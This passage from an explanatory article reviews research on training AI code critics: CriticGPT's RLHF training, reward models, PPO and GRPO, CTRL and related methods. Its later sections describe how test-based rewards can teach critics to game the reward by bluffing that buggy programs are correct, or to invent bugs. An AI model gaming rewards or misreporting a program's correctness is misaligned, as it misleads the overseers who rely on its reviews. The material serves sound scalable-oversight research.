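The "human" bugs in this experiment were also inserted deliberately. Two annotators, told to imitate realistic mistakes, made one to four small edits to each correct solution. A decline in performance on these bugs shows that the bug-maker's bugs had become less like the annotators' idea of a mistake, which may differ from the mistakes programmers make.

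The choice of reference bugs also matters. A collection of only bugs inserted into correct code gave the best result on inserted bugs, 67.5%, but the model then repaired only about 11% to 12% of the two models' natural mistakes. For a critic meant to review ChatGPT's programs, natural ChatGPT mistakes would probably be a better reference than bugs written by contractors.

### From repairing code to criticising it

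Both self-play projects train models to repair code, but neither measured whether the models became better at explaining bugs to people. Repair is also easier than criticism in one respect, because the model receives failing tests or a description of what the tests require, either of which indicates that something is wrong, whereas a critic has to determine whether there is a bug at all.

A critic's developer could reuse the faulty programs. Each comes with a correct version and a test that exposes the bug, which is much of what tampering provides, but lacks the contractor's written explanation. Wei and colleagues deliberately omitted such descriptions because their quality is hard to check automatically. In one variant of *SWE-at-Scale*, however, the model describes the bug it intends to make before writing the code. A rater or an automated judge could compare a critique with that description,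 provided the code contains the bug described.

Drift is probably a danger here too. A bug-maker rewarded whenever a critic missed a bug would have the same incentive to make strange bugs, and the critic would get better at finding bugs that rarely occur.

Older bug detectors had a similar problem. These were neural networks that flagged suspect code, which is closer to a critic's task than repairing code is. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that detectors trained on artificial bugs could exceed 90% accuracy when tested on artificial bugs, yet have a precision below 10% on real software. The researchers first trained detectors on artificial bugs to teach them the general task, then trained them on real bugs. For the three types of bug they studied, the resulting detectors also performed well on current open-source projects.

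## Training a critic on human ratings

Once OpenAI had programs with known bugs, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with RLHF, following roughly the procedure that produces ChatGPT.

### Ranking critiques beside a "gold" one

After inserting a bug, a contractor compared four critiques of the altered program: three written by models and a "gold critique", which was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor filled in the rating form for each critique and ranked all four by overall quality. Contractors were instructed to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. They also had to explain their ratings, and a more experienced colleague checked a random sample, typically 14% of each contractor's tasks.

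Contractors tended to rate their own critiques more generously than independent raters did. Even so, they sometimes judged a model's critique more helpful or comprehensive than their own. Ranking can therefore reward a critique that is better than anything the rater would have written. Imitation, which Saunders and colleagues had used to train critics of summaries, lacks this advantage because it teaches a critic to write what people would have written.

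A gold critique covers only the bugs that its author put in. In the paper's illustration, where the contractor's change makes a list that contains the same list *n* times, the program also includes this function:

```python
def reverse_list(input_list):
    return input_list[:-1:]
```

The function returns the list without its last item instead of reversing it, which requires `[::-1]`. This may just be a typo in the figure, but the gold critique does not mention it. A contractor focused on the inserted bug could easily give a critique no credit for reporting the slicing error.

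Based on the published token counts, models wrote an estimated 22,000 critiques of tampered programs and 23,000 of unmodified ones, and contractors wrote about 7,300 gold critiques. That is four critiques for each of roughly 13,000 programs. Four critiques make six pairs, so the rankings contain about 78,000 comparisons, which took several months to collect.

### Turning rankings into a score

The reward model reads a task, a program and a critique, and returns a single number. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI trained such a model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. If *r* is the score of an output, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers one output to the other:

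```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))
loss                = −ln P(the output the rater preferred)
```

If the reward model scores a gold critique at 2 and a model's critique at 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a contractor will prefer the gold critique. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor did prefer it and 1.31 if they preferred the model's critique. In the second case, training moves the two scores towards the opposite order. The prediction uses the Elo formula on a different scale, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

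Pairs from the same ranking overlap because each output appears in several of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking at once. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings for about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine outputs each, so CriticGPT's collection was fairly small by comparison.

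McAleese and colleagues trained their reward model on all the critique rankings and as many ratings of ordinary ChatGPT answers as the compute budget allowed. They tuned the mixture for accuracy on held-out critique rankings. Because the reward model predicted only overall quality, finding the inserted bug raised a critique's reward only to the extent that it had affected the contractor's overall ranking.

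### Adjusting the critic

The last stage of training needed no new human ratings. The critic wrote critiques of programs from the ratings collection, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) used the scores to adjust the critic. PPO makes the tokens in a critique more likely if the critique scores better than expected, and less likely if it scores worse. The expected score is estimated separately by a "critic" in the older reinforcement learning sense of the word.

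It is efficient to update a model several times on one batch of outputs, but the model can then change too much. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited the change with this objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

```
ratio     = new probability of a token / old probability
objective = min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)
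```

The advantage, *A*, is how much better the result was than expected, and `clip` keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For example, if a token started with a probability of 10% and ε is 0.2, the objective stops growing once the probability rises to 12% when the advantage is positive, or falls to 8% when it is negative.

The limit greatly improved results when Schulman and colleagues tested the algorithm on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The average was 0.82 with the limit. Without it, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a disastrous result on one task.

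Many small updates can still add up to a large change. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model's outputs became much more probable than they had been before reinforcement learning. They did this because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model that changes enough will produce outputs that the reward model rates more highly than people would.

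McAleese and colleagues kept CriticGPT's training close to ChatGPT's to measure what the critique data contributed. Both models, and their reward models, started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint. The researchers compared the two as critics using the same prompt, which they had adjusted by hand until ChatGPT reliably followed the required format. The main differences were that CriticGPT's training prompts were all requests for critiques and that its fine-tuning used less compute. The version the paper calls CriticGPT also searches among several possible critiques before giving one, and the results below include that search unless stated otherwise.

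### Seeded bugs: critics against contractors

On programs with inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of over 240 Elo points. ChatGPT, given only a prompt, caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, and CriticGPT caught even more.

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English. They were qualified and had time to work carefully, but spending an hour on an unfamiliar program differs from reviewing code one works on every day.

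McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques to find out why they had done worse, and gave three reasons, starting with the most important:

1. The contractors made fewer comments than the models did.
2. Many tasks required knowledge that the contractors lacked, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the inserted bugs were simply hard to spot.

Some of the models' lead in bugs caught may come from commenting on everything. Human critiques also contained far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than the models' critiques, and bug inclusion measures neither. But raters could consider both in their overall preference, and they still preferred the models' critiques by a wide margin.

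In another respect, the test was harder on the models, because the contractors had tried to insert bugs that a critic would miss, and there was no similar check on how hard the bugs were for people. ChatGPT's lead over the contractors is more informative than CriticGPT's, because only CriticGPT had trained on bugs of exactly this kind.

McAleese and colleagues presented the contractors only as representative of the people who produced OpenAI's training data. They thought it "surely possible" to find people who could outperform the models of the time, and did not conclude that models review code better than people in general. The contractors were the right comparison for OpenAI's purpose, because the critic was meant to help people like them, but the results give little indication of how CriticGPT would have compared with a project's maintainers.

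### Natural bugs: a smaller lead

CriticGPT's lead was smaller on ChatGPT answers with naturally occurring bugs that an earlier rater had caught. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 62.8% of cases and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The published margins of error, about two points for the first figure and three for the second, are for 69% confidence. At the usual 95%, they would be about twice as wide, but both results would still be clearly above 50%.

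CriticGPT beat ChatGPT and the contractors by the same margin on these programs, so ChatGPT and the contractors have equal Elo ratings here. ChatGPT was well ahead of the contractors on inserted bugs. The gap probably closed because the natural bugs in this set are easier for people to spot.

OpenAI attributed CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and fewer hallucinated bugs. Some of the lead may come from the search procedure, which ChatGPT did not have in this comparison. Adding the search procedure to ChatGPT improved its critiques, but not enough to match CriticGPT's best combinations of thoroughness and accuracy.

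McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic on work it had not been trained for. CriticGPT, this time without search, critiqued a large number of ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique marked them down that much only 6% of the time.

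The 24% covers only answers the critic had already objected to, which are presumably worse than average, while the 6% covers answers that were not selected this way, so the difference does not show that people became four times better at finding flaws. Some reviewers may also have accepted false complaints. Still, the critic evidently picked out answers that deserved closer review, even though its critique training had been on code. The other 76% of its objections did not lead to a substantially lower rating, so someone would have to read about four critiques to find each serious problem.

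### The "30 times" estimate

Larger models tend to be better critics even without special training. OpenAI had already found this in its 2022 work on summaries, where increasing the size of a model improved its critiques more than its summaries. One could therefore skip the contractors and wait for a bigger model. McAleese and colleagues estimated that to catch as many inserted bugs as the trained critic by scale alone, a model would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute. (Pre-training is the initial and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.)

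Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this kind of figure a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with an improvement such as fine-tuning, and a model without the improvement would need compute *C′* to reach the same score, then:

```
compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C
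```

A hypothetical example illustrates the estimate and why McAleese and colleagues called it a naive extrapolation. Suppose that models without critic training catch 10 percentage points more bugs for every tenfold increase in compute, and that critic training adds 15 points. If that trend continued, matching the 15-point gain through scale alone would take one and a half tenfold increases, or about 32 times as much compute (10^1.5).

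A modest error in the assumed gain from scale beyond the largest model tested changes the estimate of 30 times by a large factor. If the gain is slightly smaller, at 8 points per tenfold increase, the answer becomes 75 times, and at 12 points it is only 18 times. Nobody had trained the larger model needed to measure the gain. The gain also can't stay constant forever, because a critic cannot catch more than 100% of the bugs. If it shrinks as critics approach that limit, 30 is too low. If larger models develop new abilities, such as tracing a program's execution more reliably, 30 could be too high.

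Davidson and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their survey. They mostly calculated lower bounds by finding a smaller model with an improvement that outperformed an existing larger model without it. Most of the improvements they examined had a gain above 5, and many were above 20, so 30 is high but not extraordinary. In a comparable case, a model trained to choose the best of 100 attempted solutions to a mathematics problem was worth more than 26 times the compute.

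A model can also improve greatly at one task without improving at others. By the same measure, InstructGPT's training improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but gave no gain on many other language tests. CriticGPT's figure of 30 applies to catching inserted bugs, and its contractors had been ranking critiques of such bugs for months. Using 30 times the compute would presumably have improved a model at nearly everything, not just that task.

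Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute that went into the original model, according to Davidson and colleagues, but this figure leaves out human labour, which was a large part of the cost of CriticGPT. Some evidence suggests that specialised training remains worthwhile as models grow stronger. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's much later GPT-5 reviewed code better when it could read the whole codebase and run programs, and that dedicated training in code review improved the results further.

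### A fairer comparison with ChatGPT

The ChatGPT in these experiments was the production version, which had received much more data and fine-tuning compute than CriticGPT. Any advantage CriticGPT showed could therefore be attributed to its critique data, but the cause was unclear where it did worse. To address this, McAleese and colleagues trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of the usual data, with a training length and settings similar to CriticGPT's. Of the versions saved during training, they chose the one that caught the most inserted bugs on a validation set.

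Even without search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this reduced ChatGPT on natural bugs. This is the paper's best evidence that a model learns more about criticism from rankings of critiques than from the same amount of ordinary assistant training. The selection rule may have lowered the reduced ChatGPT's precision somewhat, since a version that catches many bugs probably also makes many comments. But the rule should, if anything, have raised its recall, and CriticGPT's recall was still higher.

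CriticGPT without search could still be less comprehensive than production ChatGPT, partly because of the critic's caution and partly because production ChatGPT had extra training. The way contractors ranked critiques may have encouraged this caution. They were instructed to favour concise critiques and avoid nitpicks. The gold critiques averaged about 126 tokens, while the models' critiques of the same programs averaged 310, so if the gold critique usually ranked high, the reward model had many examples in which the shorter critique won. Contractors could also recognise a false or trivial comment more easily than an omission. A critic that mentions the most obvious bug and stops will therefore often score better than one that keeps looking.

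## Training a critic on whether its advice fixes the program

OpenAI's contractors spent months ranking critiques for CriticGPT and often disagreed about which was better. When a program has automatic tests, researchers can score critiques without human judgments. They give each critique to a second model, the writer, which revises the program. If the revised program passes its tests, they reward the critique.

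Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic this way in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* and named the method CTRL. The critic and the writer both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and training changed only the critic. They used 18,820 problems, mostly from programming competitions, each with a set of tests.

Each critique has three parts: an analysis of the program, suggestions for improving it, and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The instructions forbid the critic to give the solution outright. Test results guide the training, so the critic is not penalized for overlooking a bug that the tests miss. Once trained, the critic sees only the problem and the program, not the test results.

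### Repairing wrong programs and sparing right ones

A critique can lead the writer to repair a wrong program, but it can also lead the writer to spoil a right one. Xie and colleagues described a critic by two probabilities. The first, p_cw, is the chance that a wrong program is right after one round of critique and revision. The second, p_cc, is the chance that a right program stays right. If a share *p* of the programs is right before a round, then:

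```
share right after the round = p × p_cc + (1 − p) × p_cw
share right in the long run = p_cw / (p_cw + 1 − p_cc)
```

The researchers simulated a strong critic and a weak one, each paired with a writer that gets 10% of its programs right. With the strong critic, the writer fixes 30% of its wrong programs (p_cw = 0.3) and keeps 90% of its right ones right (p_cc = 0.9). With the weak critic, those rates are 15% and 70%. If the writer produces 1,000 programs, 100 are right at first. After one round with the strong critic, it has fixed 270 of the 900 wrong programs and broken 10 of the right ones, so 360 (36%) are right. With the weak critic, it fixes 135 and breaks 30, so 205 (20.5%) are right.

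Over many rounds, the share of correct programs approaches 75% with the strong critic and 33% with the weak one, whatever the starting share. At those levels, each round breaks as many programs as it fixes.

Early on, the repair rate (p_cw) matters most, because nearly all the programs are wrong. Later, the probability that a correct program stays correct (p_cc) matters more. Raising the strong critic's p_cc by five percentage points would increase the long-run share of correct programs from 75% to 86%, while raising p_cw by the same amount would increase it only to 78%.

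Without a critic, each new attempt by the writer has the same 10% chance of being right, so extra attempts help only if a judge can pick out the good ones. In the simulation, a poor judge choosing among programs revised with a strong critic's help did better than a good judge choosing among independent attempts.

The model assumes both probabilities stay the same from round to round. That is doubtful, since the bugs that survive a first critique are probably the harder ones.

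### First stage: critiques written with the test results in view

The untrained model's critiques rarely led to a repair, so a reward for repairs would have given it few successes to learn from. Xie and colleagues therefore began with imitation. They ran each program on its tests and gave the model a hint that depended on the result:

- **Passes every test:** the program is correct, and brief positive feedback is enough.
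- **Fails every test:** the program is entirely wrong, and the critique should recommend a fresh start.
- **Passes some tests:** the hint gives a failing input, the expected output and the actual output.
- **Crashes:** the hint gives the code that crashed and the error message.

The researchers showed the model the hint, told it to write a critique without mentioning the hint, and discarded critiques that mentioned it anyway. They then trained the model to produce the remaining critiques without seeing the hint.

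This improved the critic's verdicts but not the overall effect of its advice. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the writer got 8.36% of programs right after one round, the same as with the untrained critic. It fixed more incorrect programs than before but also broke more than a third of the correct ones. The critic had learned to write as if it had seen the test results, but it no longer had access to them.

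*RefCritic* (2025) reports a similar gap in mathematics. Critics trained by imitation became much better at judging whether a solution was correct, but when another model used their advice to revise solutions, the solutions improved little.

### Second stage: comparing eight critiques of one program

In the second stage of training, the critic writes eight critiques of each program, and the writer produces one revision for each critique. A critique gets a reward of 1 if its revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. Some of the starting programs are already correct, so the reward also favours critiques that call for no changes to them.

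Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, the algorithm behind CriticGPT. PPO uses a separate network to estimate the expected reward, and here that network had to predict from an unfinished critique whether a different model would later produce a working program. Its estimates were noisy and training was unstable. The researchers explain that a critique works or fails as a whole, so it is hard to tell which part led to the reward. The model that revises the program adds to the noise, since the same critique can lead to many different revisions.

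They switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the company DeepSeek had introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. GRPO needs no network to predict rewards. It compares each critique with the others in its group:

```
A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

If two of the eight critiques lead to a working program, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful critique gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each unsuccessful one gets about −0.58. If only one critique succeeds, its advantage rises to about 2.65, so a rare success counts for more. Training then adjusts the critic much as PPO does, with a similar limit on each change.

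When all eight critiques succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program. This happens often with hard problems. If each critique has a 5% chance of leading to a repair, about two-thirds of the groups contain no successes.

### What CTRL achieved

The table gives results on CodeContests with Qwen2.5-Coder as the writer. Every figure is a percentage of all programs, and the columns for repaired and spoiled programs cover one round.

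| Critic | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after one round | Right after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88 | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 | 9.21 |
| GPT-4o | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67 | 12.48 |
| CTRL, first stage only | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 | – |
| CTRL, both stages | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 | 16.24 |

CTRL more than doubled the share of correct programs over five rounds, though from a low base. After one round, 11.76% of programs were correct, the same share as with an untrained critic that was given the test results. When the model writing the programs received the raw test results without a critique, the share was only 8.97%.

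GPT-4o's critiques repaired slightly more programs than CTRL's, but CTRL did better overall because its critiques broke fewer correct programs. In one round, CTRL's critiques broke about 11% of the correct programs, compared with 26% for GPT-4o and 23% for the untrained model. Over five rounds, programs that started correct and ended wrong made up 0.85% of all programs with CTRL, compared with 2.42% for each of the other two critics.

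By the same figures, CTRL's actual p_cc was about 0.89, close to the simulated strong critic's. But its p_cw was only about 0.05, because the writer repaired 4.73 of every 92.12 wrong programs. With these values, the two-probability model predicts that 22% of programs will be right after five rounds, well above the 16.24% that Xie and colleagues measured. Later rounds evidently achieved less than the first. The remaining bugs were probably harder, and the process stops as soon as the critic calls a program correct, even if it is wrong.

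How often that happens is unclear. Xie and colleagues scored the verdicts with F1, a combination of precision and recall that is low if either is low. They reported an F1 of 93% for recognising passing programs but only 45% for failing ones, up from 34% before training.

These published F1 scores don't fit well with the other results. The scores for all three versions of the critic could be correct on the same set of programs only if about nine in ten of those programs passed, but about nine in ten of the writer's first attempts fail. The researchers may have used a different sample, or the two columns may be swapped. If the columns are swapped, CTRL recognised failing programs well, but about two-thirds of the programs it approved were wrong.

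The gains were smaller on easier problems. After five rounds, the share of correct programs rose from 30.5% to 33.4% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, and from 77.8% to 78.7% on MBPP+, a set of basic exercises.

CTRL also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model it had never trained with. GPT-4o's share of correct programs on CodeContests rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round of CTRL's critiques and to 25.45% after five. After five rounds of GPT-4o's own critiques, the share was still 20.61%. A weaker model correcting a stronger one is encouraging for scalable oversight, but on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o improved more with the untrained Qwen model's critiques than with CTRL's.

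Both models date from 2024 and are several generations old. By September 2025, a model with an eighth of the parameters solved 54.2% of a slightly later LiveCodeBench set without a critic, according to *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). CTRL's percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a critic would add today, though the comparison between critics is more likely to still hold.

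### Rewarding the verdict

CTRL's reward does not directly measure whether the critic's verdict is correct. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of reward on mathematics problems. Critics rewarded only for the revised answer became either too cautious or too eager to suggest changes, depending on the exact reward formula. They got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at judging the other.

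Their own method first rewards the critic for correct verdicts, then adds the reward for successful revisions. On a standard set of competition problems, a seven-billion-parameter critic trained this way gave the correct verdict 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for one trained by CTRL's method. The revised answers were correct 58.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% with the CTRL-trained critic.

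*Critique-Coder* drops the revision step. The model reads a problem and a program, writes a critique, and ends with a verdict of "true" or "false". The reward depends only on whether that verdict is correct, not on what the critique says about the bug.

Ruan and colleagues also had a different goal, which was to make a model better at programming rather than at critiquing. They trained one model on a mixture of 80% ordinary programming problems and 20% critique problems. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 54.2% to 59.0%, compared with 56.6% after the same training without critiques. The 59.0% is probably slightly inflated, because the researchers had used LiveCodeBench to choose which version of the model to keep. The average over all their benchmarks also rose, from 44.8% to 47.2%, compared with 45.7% without critiques. Training on critiques alone lowered the average slightly, to 44.5%.

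The training did not make the model a reliable judge of its own solutions. Ruan and colleagues had it write ten solutions to each problem and critique each one 64 times, then kept the solution with the most favourable verdicts. Selecting solutions this way did not improve results. The labels may also have been too lenient for a bug-finding critic. Some tests ran so long that correct programs timed out, so the researchers labelled a program "true" if it passed more than 80% of its tests. A program that fails on one unusual kind of input could easily still be labelled "true".

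In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) trained the writer and the critic together. The writer produces eight programs for each problem, tests sort them into passes and failures, and both models learn from the results. The critic learns to predict the test result, score passing programs above failing ones, and name the type of failure, such as a timeout or misuse of a library.

The critic's scores also help train the writer, to the extent that they agree with the tests:

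```
advantage = A_i + 0.5 × ρ × S_i
```

*A_i* is the usual GRPO advantage from the tests, and *S_i* is the critic's score for the program, put on the same scale. The correlation *ρ* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the critic's ranking of the eight programs matches the test results. If *ρ* is 0.6, a program that the critic scores one standard deviation above the group's average gains 0.3, and if *ρ* is zero, the critic has no influence. In a group with both passes and failures, the extra term can separate programs with the same test result. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there are no differences in test results to compare with the critic's ranking, so the term gives the writer no signal.

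With the critic, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 48.3% over six programming benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for reinforcement learning without a critic. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, the share solved rose from 14.6% to 18.3%. The system also needed 10.7 test runs per solved problem instead of 18.6, because the critic picked out the most promising programs to test. When Cao and He trusted the critic fully on every problem, whatever the tests showed, the benchmark average fell to 46.0%.

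CTRL, *Critique-Coder* and *ExecuCritic* all need tests for every training problem, which restricts them to tasks where somebody has already defined correct behaviour. For other tasks, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) describes rewarding a critique by the share of revisions that a judge prefers to the original answer.

### Small critics that steer large agents

A coding agent works on a problem over many steps, searching files, editing code and running commands. If a critic waits for the finished program, the agent may already have spent most of its steps on a wrong idea. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to step in earlier.

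Every five or ten steps, the critic reads what the agent has done and checks for twelve kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command. It then gives a sentence or two of general advice and leaves the agent to write the code. In one case, an agent kept adding copies of a function to a file because its editing command ran at every matching line. The critic pointed out the repetition and suggested rewriting the file another way, and the agent solved the problem.

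These critics first learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model from Anthropic. The four-billion-parameter critic then trained on pairs of its own critiques. In each pair, a language model had judged one critique to be correct and clear and the other not. The critics did not learn from test results, and Gandhi and colleagues deliberately kept critiques from failed attempts because they thought success depends more on the agent than on the critic.

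They tested the critics with six larger agents on SWE-bench Verified. The best small critic for each agent raised the share of solved issues by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. GLM-4.7-Flash gained the most, going from 21.6% to 37.6%. Some agents also became cheaper to run because they finished sooner. With Qwen3-Next, the cost per issue, including the critic, fell from $0.08 to $0.03, while the share solved rose from 20.0% to 25.2%.

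The improvement came partly from more frequent submission, as well as better diagnosis. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in 83% of its runs with a critic, compared with 36% without one. In the runs with a critic, the system also reminded it to submit when it was running out of steps. Even an untrained critic raised its score by 8.2 points. The results for another agent, GPT-OSS-120B, are stronger evidence that the training itself was worthwhile. Its score fell from 20.4% without a critic to 16.8% with the untrained one, but rose to 34.8% with the trained one.

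The researchers also let Claude Opus 4.6 give detailed advice, including code. Qwen3-32B then solved 40.6% of the issues, compared with 26.8% when the same critic gave only general advice. In 23 of 50 sampled issues, Qwen3-32B copied more than 30% of the lines it submitted from the critic. A high repair rate can therefore mean that the critic solved the problem itself.

### Why advice that helps a model may not help a person

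A repair shows that the writer produced a working program after reading the critique. It does not show that the critique identified the bug. One of the critiques that Xie and colleagues published illustrates the difference. The task is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The program counts the substrings that meet the first condition, counts those that meet the second, and ends with:

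```python
return count_0s + count_1s
```

The program counts a substring twice if it meets both conditions. For the string "01" and *k* = 1, it returns 6, although the string has only three substrings. Subtracting the overlap fixes the error.

CTRL's critique mentions a problem with overlap, but it also wrongly claims that the program fails to consider every substring. It then recommends replacing the method with nested loops that check each substring. A writer that follows this advice can get the right answers, which would earn the critique the full reward in training. A person looking for the bug would have to work out which complaint was real, and might replace a fast program with a slow one.

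Programs revised on CTRL's advice resembled the originals less than those revised on the untrained critic's advice, with an average similarity (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.31 against 0.48. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs revised on CTRL's advice exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.5% without a critic. Rewriting a short program takes a model little compute, but a programmer who has to understand and maintain the code would usually prefer to change one line.

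A model may not need an explanation of a bug to fix it. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave five models faulty programs with different kinds of feedback. The models fixed the program in 53.1% of cases when told only "The code is wrong. Please fix it.", in 48.8% when given critiques from a model that had not seen the correct solution, and in 62.9% when that same model wrote its critiques with the solution in view. So part of a critic's success may come simply from telling the model fixing the code to look again, though a person told only that the code is wrong would still have to find the bug.

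*ExecuCritic*'s diagnoses have a related limit. The critic learns to name the type of failure that the tests produced, but one of those types is that the program gave a wrong answer, which is already clear from running the test.

Training on repairs can teach a critic to locate mistakes, even though the reward doesn't require it. Locating a mistake is often the easiest way to get it fixed. *RefCritic* rewards both a correct verdict and a successful revision, and its critics learned to identify the wrong step in a mathematical solution without training on labelled steps.

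One way to make critiques more useful to people is to reward readability as well as repair. *Beyond Correct Patches* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a model on the same faulty program. All three found the same three defects and wrote a correct repair, but one explanation was repetitive and disorganised, and another contained conflicting advice. The third version was trained on examples of feedback that came with a working repair and scored well for qualities such as brevity and clear reasons. In a study with 200 developers, beginners preferred its feedback in 71.5% of comparisons.

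Programmers may also like feedback that doesn't help them fix bugs. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote Python's error messages to make them easier to follow. Programmers saw benefits in the new messages but did not reliably fix more bugs, work faster or need fewer attempts.

A failing test may help both kinds of reader, because a model can use its output and a person can run it to see what goes wrong. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from *ExecuCritic*, trained one model to write a test for a reported bug and another to repair the program until it passed the test. Whether the tests helped depended on which model wrote them. On SWE-bench Verified, the untrained repair model solved 61.2% of the issues without tests, 57.3% with tests from an untrained test writer, and 65.3% with tests from a stronger model,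 GPT-5.6-sol.

After Tao and colleagues trained both models, the pair solved 72.6% of the issues, though the trained repair model solved 68.3% on its own. The share of the test writer's tests that failed on the buggy program and passed on the correct one rose from 22.2% to 62.2%.

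## How a reward can teach a critic to invent bugs or overlook them

A critic can support a claim that a program is buggy with an input that makes the program fail, which anyone can run. Short of a formal proof, it has no comparable evidence that a program is correct, because a program that has passed every test so far may still fail the next one.

Rewards based on tests usually don't account for this difference and count any program that passes as correct. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of training problems, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Such gaps do more harm than random grading errors, which tend to cancel out over many attempts, because a test suite that misses a particular bug rewards the same wrong answer every time.

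### When "correct" pays better than finding the bug

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when reinforcement learning teaches a model to call buggy programs correct. Their reward has three possible payments:

- **"Correct":** pays *b* for any program, because the reward cannot check the claim.
- **"Buggy" with an input that exposes a bug:** pays *r*.
- **"Buggy" with an input that exposes nothing:** pays 0.

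On a buggy program, a critic that answers "correct" always gets a reward of *b*. If it tries to find the bug instead, it gets *r* only if its counterexample works. If that happens with probability *p*, the average reward for trying is *p* × *r*.

GRPO, the training method behind CTRL, compares each answer with the average of its group. Suppose that *k* of the *n* answers in a group are bluffs and the rest are attempts. The expected values are then:

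```
average reward          = (k × b + (n − k) × p × r) / n
advantage of a bluff    = (n − k)/n × (b − p × r)
advantage of an attempt = k/n × (p × r − b)
```

The mix of answers affects how strongly training changes the model's behaviour, but the direction depends only on whether *pr* is larger than *b*. If it is, training favours looking for the bug. One of the models in the study gave a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts, so *r* had to be more than 1/0.735, or about 1.36, times *b*. If the reward for answering "correct" is 0.30, the reward for a valid counterexample must be at least 0.41. At 0.39, the average reward for an attempt would be only about 0.29, so training would favour bluffing.

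This derivation subtracts the group's average but, unlike CTRL's version of GRPO, does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that dividing would move the break-even point to *r* = *b* for one of their models, but they did not train a model that way.

### The pull of correct programs

The calculation so far covers only buggy programs. On a correct program, the verdict "buggy" never earns a reward, so training rightly pushes the model towards "correct". But training on one program also changes the model's verdicts on others. Bottman and Oblomkov studied two code models and found that an update from a correct program moved the verdict on buggy programs almost as far as an update from another buggy program did. Training on correct programs therefore makes the model more inclined to call any program correct, including a buggy one.

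The reward for counterexamples must also be large enough to overcome this pull, which raised the required *pr/b* from 1 to about 2.1 for both models at the start of training. The pull fades as the model learns to consistently give the right verdict on correct programs, because a group of identical answers with identical rewards gives the model nothing to learn from. A model trained at a ratio between 1 and 2.1 should therefore get worse at reporting bugs before it gets better.

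If the reward for counterexamples is too high, the spillover goes the other way, and training on buggy programs makes the model more inclined to call everything buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated that this begins at a *pr/b* of about 2.15 to 2.2. That leaves almost no ratio at which a model reports more bugs from the first step without also starting to reject correct programs.

### An experiment with 7,358 small bugs

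To test these predictions, the researchers took 974 short Python exercises and had a program change each reference solution in one place, for instance by swapping a comparison or shifting a constant by one. They kept a mutant only if it failed a hidden test that the original passed, which left 7,358 mutants from 726 exercises. In one example, the function computes a term of an arithmetic progression:

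```python
return a + (n - 1) * d   # reference
return a + (n - 2) * d   # mutant
```

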